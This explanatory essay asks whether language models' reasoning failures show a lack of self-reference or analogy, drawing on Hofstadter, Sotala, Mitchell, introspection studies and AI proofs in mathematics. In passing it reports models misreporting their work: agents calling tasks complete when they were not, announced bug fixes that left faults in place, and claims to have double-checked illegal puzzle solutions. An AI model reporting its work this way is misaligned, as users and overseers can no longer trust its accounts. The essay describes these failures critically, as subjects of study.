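# Do language models lack self-reference or analogy-making? What their reasoning failures can show

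## What the question means and how it arose

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and, lately, prove theorems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, described the models' abilities as "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) but fail at some basic tasks.

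One explanation of the unevenness is that language models lack some component of general intelligence, and that their extensive knowledge and practice usually hide the gap. The work of Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), suggests two candidates for the missing component: analogy, the ability to see one situation as like another, and self-reference, the ability of a system to represent and monitor itself. It is hard to settle whether models lack either, partly because people confuse several meanings of "self-reference", and partly because the way these models work makes some kinds of failure likely for ordinary reasons.

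### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, and an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 of them.

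In a forward pass, tokens enter the model as lists of numbers and go through many layers of simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. The strengths of these connections are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each position in the text draw on the earlier positions most relevant to it.

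After training, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so conversations don't change them. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the model as a mathematical function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt *p*, returns an answer *a*, and keeps no record of either. A chatbot appears to remember earlier messages because the software gives the model the earlier conversation again at every turn. The text the model receives is called its context. Any information the model uses about the present situation must be in that context or in the weights.

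The way a language model processes text matters for self-reference because it limits how the model could observe itself. Within a forward pass, signals travel only from the first layer to the last. The last layer's output at one position reaches the first layer at the next position only as a token of text. But attention also gives later positions access to intermediate results computed at earlier positions, which contain much more information than the visible words. A model could therefore, in principle, have information about its own processing that someone reading its text would lack. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses that information.

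Writing out the reasoning loosens the limits somewhat. A model that has to answer at once gets very few passes to work out the problem, but writing intermediate steps first gives it many more and lets it reread its partial results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which putting step-by-step worked examples in the prompt raised a model's accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems from 16% to 47%. Developers have since built "reasoning systems" that routinely write out such steps before giving a final answer.

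Many models now also work as agents, which take actions such as running code or searching the web. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, what it may do and what it carries from step to step. A harness can call the same model twice, once to produce an answer and once to criticise it. Researchers often describe this as self-reflection, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that it is debatable whether the model or the harness is doing the reflecting. The same doubt applies to many results about self-reference, since an agent may catch its own mistakes because someone wrote a program that makes it look for them.

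### Analogy

Analogy here means seeing that two situations share a structure of relations and using what one knows of the first to complete the second. For example, a Londoner crossing a street at home looks right first. In Paris, cars drive on the other side of the road, so a Londoner who copies this habit exactly will look the wrong way. The relation that carries over is to look first towards the traffic in the nearest lane, which comes from the right in London and from the left in Paris.

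The example also shows why analogy is hard to test in a language model. A model will very likely answer correctly if asked which way to look in Paris, but many guidebooks give this advice, so the model may have learned it as a fact about Paris. A correct answer is evidence of analogy only if the model could not have memorised it. Researchers therefore use counterfactual tasks, which change the conventions of familiar tasks so that memorised answers no longer help, for instance by reordering the alphabet in a letter puzzle.

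### Three senses of self-reference

Self-reference means that a system or statement is about itself. The term covers at least three abilities, and a model could have any one of them without the other two.

Linguistic self-reference is a property of statements. For example, "This sentence has five words" is about itself. A reader can confirm that it is true by counting the words, which requires no knowledge of their own mind, and a language model likewise needs no information about its own workings. Skill with such sentences, or with the self-referring constructions of mathematical logic, is therefore skill with language or logic as a subject.

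Self-monitoring means noticing one's own errors and the limits of one's own knowledge, and acting on this. Psychologists describe it as a loop of monitoring and control, in which a system assesses its own work and uses the assessment to decide whether to go on, check, change its approach or ask for help. A coding agent completes this loop when it runs the tests before reporting a bug as fixed. Van Duijn and colleagues cite agents that did not complete it, and that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Either monitoring or control can fail. A system may not detect that something is wrong, or it may have a usable signal of doubt but not act on it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the evidence that models act on such signals is weaker than the evidence that they have them.

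Self-reference also includes judging one's own abilities. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from a lighter tier of the same family, estimated similar scores for themselves on an index of general capability.

The third sense, introspective access, is the hardest to pin down. A speaker has it if its reports about its own internal states are caused by those states and not merely inferred from general knowledge. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a lenient test: a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their case study concerned temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A high temperature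 tends to produce odder text, so a model can correctly infer that its temperature is high from the oddness of a sentence it has just written. A causal process does link the setting to the report, but it runs through the visible sentence, so anyone who read that sentence could have drawn the same conclusion.

Song and colleagues objected on this ground in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) and repeated the study with more prompts and settings. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and models told to write a "factual" one reported a low temperature. A model also judged its own temperature no better than a different model did from the same text. The lenient definition leaves out privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains as knowing one's current states in a different way from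 how others know them.

The stricter reading seems right for this question, since nobody doubts that language models can draw inferences from visible text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) turns this reading into two requirements that an experiment can check. Changing the internal state must change the report ("grounding"), and the influence must stay inside the network rather than pass through text the model has already written ("internality"). A model would meet both if experimenters altered its internal activity without changing the text and the model correctly reported the change.

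A model may correctly predict facts about itself, such as how it would respond to a question, without any access to its current internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, prefers to call this self-modelling or self-knowledge and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. This report follows that usage.

### The exchange of September 2026

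The question took its present form in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, a blog post that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on 1 September 2026, and in the replies to it. Many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, including Aaronson, had come to believe that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference and "strange loops". A strange loop is Hofstadter's term for a system with several levels in which moving through the levels leads back to the start, so that the system comes to represent itself. Aaronson argued that AI now outperforms most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, and that no one had to build self-reference into it. Models became able to talk about themselves through the same training that let them talk about everything else.

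Aaronson set aside two possible exceptions. One was the standing instructions that give a model its name and role, which intelligent behaviour does not need. The other was the cycle in which a model processes its own output before producing each new token, which Aaronson dismissed as "just dynamical feedback". Some readers thought this dismissal too hasty and saw the cycle as the essence of a strange loop. Aaronson allowed that a strange loop might have emerged in language models without anyone designing it, but doubted that anyone who had not grown up on Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to describe them.

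A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, then suggested the opposite. The commenter wrote that language models have huge blind spots despite their performance, so self-reference might be the key to what they lack, "or not". Hofstadter had more than one idea about the mind, and the models were rather good at analogy. Perhaps intelligence includes both analogy and self-reference, and models have major weaknesses because they have only analogy.

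The commenter's one example is weak. The commenter claimed that an AI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but could not explain its proof, while a human could. The proof showed that a smooth flow under a smooth external force can break down in finite time, and a computer checked it in the formal language Lean. It is 166 pages long, and Aaronson (2026) noted in *Archive for September, 2026* that probably no human had read and understood it by mid-September. The commenter gave no evidence that the model had tried to explain the proof and failed. However, the hypothesis does not depend on this example, and there are better examples of blind spots.

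The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Aaronson's claim is about what engineers had to build in, and the evidence for it is that models converse well about themselves and about Gödel's theorem, which is mostly linguistic self-reference. The Hacker News commenter starts from errors that models make and don't catch, so the concern there seems to be self-monitoring. Another reader there said explicitly that models confidently make false statements because they don't know the scope of their own knowledge. Alexis Hunt, the first to comment under Aaronson's post, thought the most relevant kind of self-reference was introspection. Hunt described a model that had slipped a Russian word into a reply and, when asked why, answered that multilingual models are known to do this. The explanation may well be right, but the model could have given it about any other model. All of these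 claims could be true, since models could discuss self-reference fluently without anyone having built it in and still be poor at noticing their own mistakes or observing their own states.

In another comment under the post, a reader said that Hofstadter meant strange loops to explain consciousness, not intelligence. Aaronson left the question of consciousness open. The hypotheses below do not depend on the answer, because they concern only what models can and cannot do.

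### Four hypotheses

Four explanations of the blind spots are worth holding against the evidence.

1. Self-reference is missing. Models lack self-monitoring or introspective access, perhaps both, and the blind spots follow from that.
2. Analogy is missing. What looks like analogy in a model is recall of similar text, and it gives out when a situation is new enough.
3. Both are present but unreliable. Models can make analogies and can monitor themselves, but they do so in some settings and not in others.
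4. The failures have some other cause, such as the division of text into tokens, the lack of memory between calls, gaps in the training text or a poor harness.

The first two each claim both that a model lacks an ability and that this lack causes its failure. A model might lack introspective access, for example, but fail at a puzzle for an unrelated reason. It may miscount the letters in a word simply because it receives tokens instead of letters, however well it can observe itself.

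Telling a missing ability from an unreliable one also takes some care. Van Duijn and colleagues face the same problem with models that correctly state what another person believes but don't act accordingly. They consider three possibilities: the model lacks the capacity, has it but does not use it unprompted, or represents the relevant information without connecting it to the choice of action. In the last two cases the ability is unreliable rather than missing, and each case calls for a different remedy. If a reminder in the prompt restores the ability, the model already had it. Occasional failure proves little by itself, since people who can correctly describe the method of long division still make mistakes when dividing 12,345 by 42.

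The errors grouped under "language models fail at easy things" may have nothing in common except that they surprise people, so a hypothesis that fits one of them may be quite wrong about another.

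## Failures that capable models still show in use

By autumn 2026, AI systems were helping to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November, Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new results, all with proofs in Lean. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. With Matei Coiculescu, they had proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge had also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

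Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a much more uneven record in *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means watching whether the training of a new model is going as planned, but only 25% for tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

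The 25% success rate doesn't show a blind spot, meaning a failure at something that looks easy given what else the model can do, because this kind of code is hard for people too. The 79% is weak evidence about self-monitoring, since the agents were watching another system's training and not their own work. OpenAI's figures also cover only tasks that were already defined. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

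The change over time is more informative. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. If the agents lacked some component in March, either they gained it by October or most of those failures had other causes. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would have completed about 21% of the longer tasks in October (0.46 × 0.46), but they completed 35%. Perhaps they recover from some of their errors, the failures cluster in particular kinds of task, or researchers hand over only the more routine long tasks.

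### Sotala's collection of simple failures

For failures at easy things, a better source is Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post that appeared in the spring of 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI. Kaj Sotala collected mistakes from personal use and from other people's reports. The main ones were these:

| Task | Models | What went wrong |
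| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve a sliding puzzle in the fewest moves | Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | Illegal moves, and unsupported claims that a solution was the shortest |
| Coach a user, asking one question at a time | Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7, GPT models up to 4o | Several questions at once |
| Play noughts and crosses | Claude Sonnet 3.5, o1 | Repeated losses to the same strategy |
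| Fix a bug in a program | Claude Sonnet 3.6, o1 | Announced fixes that left the fault in place |
| Continue a story | Claude, version not stated | A character touches an item in the pocket of a jacket she has left in a closet |

The puzzle had six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a solution in which pieces vanished and reappeared, although it had written in its reasoning that it had double-checked the answer several times. When Sotala asked about the seventh move, Claude found one mistake in it but missed another, and its correction was still illegal. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves. The true minimum is 15, which is easy to confirm because each move shifts one piece by one square, and the distances from the pieces' starting squares to their targets add up to 15.

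In another attempt, Sotala first asked Claude how to find the shortest solution to this type of puzzle, without showing it the puzzle. Claude named a suitable algorithm and, when given the puzzle in the next message, wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. So the model had the knowledge it needed but had not used it when asked directly earlier. In terms of the four hypotheses, this looks like an unreliable ability rather than a missing one.

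Commenters under the post soon reported correct answers to the puzzle from three other models, o1, o3 and o4-mini-high, the last on the day of its release in April 2025. At least two of the three wrote a program to search through the possible moves. The puzzle is easy for a person with a board or a pencil but noticeably harder without one. The commenter who tested o3 had first tried to solve it by writing only text, as a model would, and repeatedly lost track of the pieces before reaching a 15-move solution.

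Sotala had expected successes of this kind and argued in advance that they would prove nothing. Any of these tasks would be trivial to teach, so if a later model passed every test on the list, its developers might simply have trained it on those tests. The failures mattered, in Sotala's view, because they showed that all the training the models had already received did not carry over to problems an elementary school pupil could often solve. This suggested that the models would also fail at anything else that was new to them.

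This is right about the particular puzzles, but less right about puzzles of the same kind. How far solving a puzzle should raise one's confidence that a model can generalise to new problems depends on how much more likely a model that generalises is to solve it than one that doesn't. Once a puzzle has been public long enough for developers to train on it, either model will probably solve it, so success is almost no evidence of generalisation. A model that generalises is much more likely to solve a freshly made puzzle than one that doesn't, so success on it is evidence of generalisation. Sotala's argument requires this difference, because without it failure on a fresh puzzle wouldn't be evidence against generalisation.

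Sotala did change position, because of an argument rather than a test result. The original post gave about 70% confidence that reasoning models would not change the post's conclusions. In the discussion, Sotala considered how such a model might do better and noticed that it could avoid many of the errors through a general habit of repeatedly asking itself whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted something established earlier. Developers could probably train that habit, so Sotala cut the 70% to "30% at most". On this account, much of what the models lacked was self-monitoring, which they could learn.

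### Which failures remain in late 2026

The sliding puzzle is therefore a poor example of something models cannot do. Sotala's other examples involve models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are not evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 until someone repeats them on those models, preferably with new stories and new bugs.

A current model shows a similar failure. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, short proofs in ordinary mathematical language and asked it to write the same arguments in Lean. One was a correct proof that for any symmetric matrix *A* of real numbers, the trace of *A*² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least zero. The proof first changed coordinates so that *A* became diagonal. The Lean version skipped that step and used the symmetry of *A* directly. Another proof was wrong because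 it factorised *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation.

The second case is partly the fault of the request, which also required code that Lean would accept, and Lean would not accept a faithful translation of a false step. In the matrix case, Lean could have expressed the requested change of coordinates, but the model produced a different, shorter argument. That would satisfy a user who wanted only a proof of the theorem, but a user who wanted to check their own argument might take Lean's acceptance as confirmation that it was sound.

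A few exchanges can show that a failure happens, but they are poor evidence of how often. People post surprising cases and seldom post ordinary ones. Model output is also partly random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. A model that failed at an easy task once in 10,000 tries would still produce a hundred anecdotes per million attempts. Isolated successes are equally weak evidence. Sotala found that GPT-4.5 followed the coaching instruction in one brief test, and sensibly added that more tries were needed. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

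Systematic testing is the remedy, but it has become more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Mitchell on jagged intelligence

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked on analogy, treats uneven ability as the central fact about language models. Among people, one skill often predicts another. Someone who can do advanced mathematics, for example, can nearly always do a school word problem. Mitchell argues that this inference fails for language models, which may do very well on one problem and badly on another that looks much the same to a person.

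Mitchell's main example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025 the researchers found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems.

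The kiwi result fits both the second hypothesis and thin training coverage, and a lower score alone cannot distinguish between them. It may be a failure of analogy, since a model with a firm grasp of the relations in the problem would ignore the size of the kiwis. But school problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them may have learned to use every number it finds.

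High scores can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 but much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems or very similar ones. A neural network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions was highly accurate partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. Mitchell recommends that AI researchers adopt the control experiments psychologists use with babies and animals, who also may not solve a task the way an adult would.

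Mitchell also attributes the jaggedness to several differences between people and language models. People seek information actively, have bodies, care about the consequences of what they do and have a sense of self, whereas a language model learns by passively predicting the next word and has "no conception of itself". This explanation is close to the first hypothesis, but any of these differences could be the relevant one, and the essay's examples do not show whether the failures come from lacking a self or lacking a body. Mitchell's description of the failures is more convincing than the explanation, although the numerical examples come from models that newer ones have surpassed.

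### The Navier–Stokes example

The Hacker News commenter who proposed that models lack self-reference was thinking of a different sort of failure, in which a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem but could not explain the Lean proof. The claim that a model solved the problem is close to the truth. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved statements C and D of the official problem, the versions on which the equations can break down. In the proof, a fluid at rest develops a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite.

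People did some of the work behind the AI proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that found the proof. Its staff assigned versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, gave them the system's earlier result on the Euler equations and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the approach also owed much to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the strategy of building a breakdown out of infinitely many smooth layers.

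The second half of the commenter's claim has much less support. OpenAI's system produced a written proof after about 88 hours, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. So there was never a Lean proof that the system could not put into words.

The paper was badly written, however. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Buckmaster, describing AI-written mathematics on the Euler equations, told colleagues in a public statement that the first proof a model generated was "the most horrendous I have ever read".

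This is good evidence of poor exposition. A writer who cannot tell which steps of an argument matter most will explain it badly, and identifying those steps may well require some grasp of one's own reasoning. But OpenAI published the paper three days after the agents found the proof, and a hurried draft is weak evidence of how well a model could teach the argument to a specialist if asked. Buckmaster said that the paper he and Alpöge rushed out was not well written either.

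GPT-6 Astra Ultra has explained a piece of the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues suspected that the Lean code did not match the written paper, and asked the model to look for discrepancies in one lemma. It found one in under four minutes. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a certain function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code needs *m* + 5. The model traced this difference to the different ways the two proofs make an infinite sum converge. Bastounis and colleagues confirmed the difference themselves. They had named the lemma and told the model what they suspected, so the task was much easier than explaining the whole proof, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general inability to explain Lean.

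The same work supports the commenter on one point. The 166-page paper does not fully explain what Lean checked, because the paper and the Lean code sometimes prove different bounds by different arguments. Lean confirms the theorem, but readers still have to examine the written argument separately.

The closest support for the claim that a human could explain the proof comes from a related result, the forced Euler proof. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon on 8 September that Buckmaster had explained some of its key ideas over the phone, which made "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking that proof. The mathematicians who spoke to NPR two weeks later were still struggling with OpenAI's own proof.

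A case from November fits the commenter's description more closely. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is enormous and exists only in Lean, and Tao ranked it as the least "digested" of the three new results. Mathematicians were trying to extract its strategy from the code, with Alpöge available to help. In this case, a system delivered a checked proof without an explanation. To test whether it could have supplied one, someone could ask it to explain the proof and have specialists judge the answer.

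### Rival explanations

Researchers have more clearly documented the opposite failure, in which a model explains a procedure correctly but does not follow it. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked two models whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the result is −0.79. GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models described the method for comparing decimals correctly, and Claude got the same comparison right when using it as a teaching example.

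Zhang argues that a model learns to predict textbook descriptions of a method separately from the results of calculations. Next-token prediction doesn't force the model to use the description when it calculates, so it can be good at one and bad at the other. Zhang also claims that the model's representation of a number blends the many contexts in which that number occurs, and that its layers approximate arithmetic instead of performing it exactly. Zhang concludes that the gap comes from the design of these models and that larger ones will have it too.

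That conclusion is too strong for the systems people now use. Zhang studied models without outside tools or explicit reasoning steps, and acknowledges a proof by Li and colleagues that writing intermediate steps greatly enlarges the class of problems a transformer can solve. Zhang calls such steps compensation rather than a cure, but people also do long division on paper, and nobody concludes that they cannot divide. Control is still an issue, because a model with a reliable method available must recognise when to use it. Sotala's Claude knew a search algorithm but did not use it until a general question brought it up. If this is the main problem, it is a failure of self-monitoring or something very close to it.

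Several more ordinary mechanisms could produce the same errors. Splitting text into tokens makes letters hard to count, because a model has to learn each token's spelling separately. It also hides layout. The sliding puzzle looks like a square to a person, but the model receives it as a single line of tokens with markers for the line breaks, so a tile directly below another comes several tokens later.

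Weak visual perception can also cause failures when a puzzle comes as a picture. The system must convert the image into lists of numbers, and if it misplaces one piece, even sound reasoning will lead to a wrong answer. This is a concern for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. A tester can check for it by supplying the same scene as text. Weak perception cannot explain the failure on Sotala's puzzle, which was presented as text.

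In the noughts and crosses example, the player beat o1 again and again within a single conversation and kept urging it to try something new. The earlier losses were still in the context, so o1 must have failed to draw the right lesson from them. A lack of lasting memory better explains repeated mistakes by agents that work for days and have to drop earlier text to make room.

When a model's training data has few examples of something, the model falls back on habit. Sotala asked Claude to write a character aged two or three, and Claude gave the character the thoughts of an older child, even though it had just described how a toddler thinks. Few stories portray a toddler's mind realistically, so Claude probably followed the way fiction usually writes children. When told to make the text more age-appropriate, it did so without trouble. Sotala compares this to a theory by another LessWrong writer,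 Thane Ruthenis, in which a model retrieves the most similar "template" and fills in the details. Analogy is roughly finding a similar case and adapting it, so if Ruthenis is right, models do make analogies but don't adapt them carefully enough to the case at hand.

The sliding puzzle shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure from a single example. Claude could have lost track of the pieces because of the one-line layout, because it had no board to look at, because puzzles with three gaps are rare in its training text, or because it did not notice its own illegal moves. Claude solved the puzzle when given a different prompt, so it did not lack the necessary knowledge. But the new prompt also led it to write a program that kept track of the pieces, so the success does not explain why Claude could not track them itself.

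## Arguments that intelligence needs analogy and self-reference

The reason to look for analogy and self-reference in particular comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who argued long before ChatGPT that analogy is the core of thought and that a self is a strange loop. A model's failure on a sliding puzzle doesn't specifically suggest that it lacks either ability. Readers often conflate Hofstadter's two claims. The claim about analogy is clearly about intelligence, while the one about the self is mainly about consciousness, though part of it matters for intelligence too.

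### Analogy as the core of thought

Hofstadter argues in "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", an essay in *Presidential Lectures*, that analogy is nearly all of cognition. Cognitive scientists usually treat it as one kind of reasoning among several. In his view, every concept is a bundle of analogies, and thinking consists of moving from one bundle to another through further analogies.

The argument starts from the fact that no two chairs are exactly alike. Recognising a new one as a chair therefore means matching it inexactly to earlier ones, and Hofstadter counts any such match as an analogy. The word "shadow" shows how loose these matches can be. Dry land behind a mountain range lies in a "rain shadow". The green patch under a tree after a snowfall could be called a snow shadow. A war leaves a kind of shadow in a population for decades, because the people it killed had no more children.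 The materials differ, but in each case an obstacle blocks a flow and leaves a gap behind it.

Analogy can also call up whole memories. Hofstadter was once trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word, and hoped the answer would begin with a silent "k". As that hope faded, he remembered waiting, fifteen years earlier, at the far end of a pier in a Danish fishing village in case a friend looked for him there. Both were romantic long shots that he had preferred to a more ordinary search. Letters look nothing like a pier, so the link must have come from the shared relations. Hofstadter calls the general process the "central cognitive loop", in which a memory comes to mind, the mind unpacks some of its parts, and something in those parts calls up the next memory by analogy.

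*Surfaces and Essences* (2013), which Hofstadter wrote with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander, builds on the same idea. It claims that thought depends on concepts and concepts depend on analogies, in a passage quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Hofstadter* (2013). The *FARG Research Overview*, from Hofstadter's research group at the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, goes further. It describes brains as making analogies many times per second, with a smooth continuum from recognising the colour red to recognising the irony of a surgeon dying of a disease she had often cured in others.

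This claim is so broad that it makes "intelligence needs analogy" close to true by definition. If recognising red is an analogy, then any program that sorts photographs makes analogies, and so does any language model that uses the word "chair" correctly. Hofstadter admits that the view may be "overly ambitious". A narrower claim, more useful for judging language models, is that intelligence needs the ability to find relations shared by situations that look different and that nobody has already linked. A model could lack that ability and still write fluently.

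### The self as a strange loop

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* is so full of self-reference that Landsman (2007), in a review of Hofstadter's later book *I Am a Strange Loop*, called the theme "a veritable obsession". But in the preface to the anniversary edition, Hofstadter (1999) presents the central question as what a self is, and how one can come out of matter "as selfless as a stone". In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter (2007) complained that people had liked the first book for many reasons but had seldom noticed this question.

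So the commenter who told Aaronson that Hofstadter was explaining consciousness was largely right, and the thesis about intelligence comes more from the book's readers than from Hofstadter.

Hofstadter doesn't entirely separate thinking from consciousness, however. He titled one chapter of *I Am a Strange Loop* "Consciousness = Thinking". In a 1995 passage, which the computer scientist James Marshall quotes in *Metacat* (2002), Hofstadter wrote that brains seem to owe their consciousness to two features, concepts linked to past experience and the ability to monitor themselves. Self-monitoring, he wrote, lets a system form a model of itself and gives it "an enormous degree of self-control and open-endedness".

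Self-control is the part of the strange-loop thesis that bears on intelligence, because a system without this ability should do worse at some tasks. The 1995 passage is also the closest Hofstadter comes in these writings to the Hacker News commenter's suggestion that a mind needs both analogy and self-reference.

### How a formula can be about itself

Hofstadter's model for a strange loop is a proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had written *Principia Mathematica*, a system for deriving mathematics from a few axioms by mechanical rules for handling strings of symbols. They had tried to keep self-reference out of the system, but Gödel showed that it still allowed self-reference because numbers can stand for formulas.

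The code works like this. Give each symbol a number, say 2 for "0" and 6 for "=". The formula "0=0" then becomes the sequence 2, 6, 2. Use these as powers of the first three prime numbers and multiply:

2² × 3⁶ × 5² = 4 × 729 × 25 = 72,900

Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way, so anyone who knows the code can turn 72,900 back into "0=0".

A statement about the number can now also be a statement about the formula. For example, 72,900 is divisible by 4 but not by 8, so the exponent of 2 in its prime factorization is exactly 2. Under the code, this means that the formula begins with the symbol "0". More complicated facts translate as well. "This formula follows from those two" becomes a calculation with three numbers, and "this formula has a proof" becomes a very complicated property of a single number.

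It remains to get a formula to be about its own number. The formula cannot simply contain that number, because a formula's code number is always far larger than any number written out inside it. Gödel's solution was to have the formula describe the number instead. Take an incomplete formula with a gap, marked *x*, which means roughly:

*Putting the number x into the gap in formula number x gives a formula that has no proof.*

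This incomplete formula has a code number of its own. Call it *k*, and put *k* in the gap:

*Putting the number k into the gap in formula number k gives a formula that has no proof.*

Following the instruction in that sentence produces the sentence itself. It is therefore a statement about numbers that also means it has no proof in the system. If the system could prove it, the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove this one, which is therefore true.

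Hofstadter compares the trick to the label on a box of Morton Salt, which shows a girl holding a box of Morton Salt. Her arm covers the part of the small box where an even smaller girl would appear, so the picture doesn't go on forever. Shoppers still recognise the self-reference by analogy, because the small box matches the shape and colours of the one in their hands.

Gödel's formula connects Hofstadter's two theses. The mapping Russell intended makes the formula about numbers, and a second mapping, which Gödel added, makes it about formulas. Hofstadter calls an exact mapping of this kind "a formalized and strict analogy". On this account, self-reference is an analogy in which one of the two things compared is the system itself.

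That seems right as an account of how someone might discover the proof, since Gödel had to see that chains of formulas and chains of calculations could share a structure. It is less convincing about what self-reference requires afterwards, because once the code exists, a simple program can turn formulas into numbers and back without detecting any likeness between them. So a system could handle self-referring statements by rule and still be poor at analogy in general.

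Hofstadter also compares the levels at which we understand mathematics and ourselves. Mathematicians normally find out whether a statement has a proof by trying to derive it from the axioms, but they can tell from the meaning of Gödel's formula alone that no derivation will work. Similarly, people understand themselves through their hopes and beliefs, and feel that these cause their actions, while knowing almost nothing about their own neurons. This comparison is looser than the one between formulas and numbers. A person who notices a mistake can correct it, but Gödel's formula cannot act on its own meaning, so self-monitoring needs something that the formula lacks.

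### Copycat and Metacat

Hofstadter's group also wrote programs to try out these ideas. Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, who later wrote about the jagged intelligence of language models, worked for six years on the best-known program, Copycat. It solves puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" Most people would probably replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer *ijl*.

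The same rule can't be applied to *xyz*, because *z* has no successor. Mitchell and Hofstadter ruled out wrapping around to *a* so that a solver would have to rethink the problem. The solver could replace the last letter with *d*, giving *xyd*. A more elegant answer uses the fact that *xyz* is at the end of the alphabet, as *abc* is at the beginning. If everything is reversed, the first letter should move one step back, which gives *wyz*.

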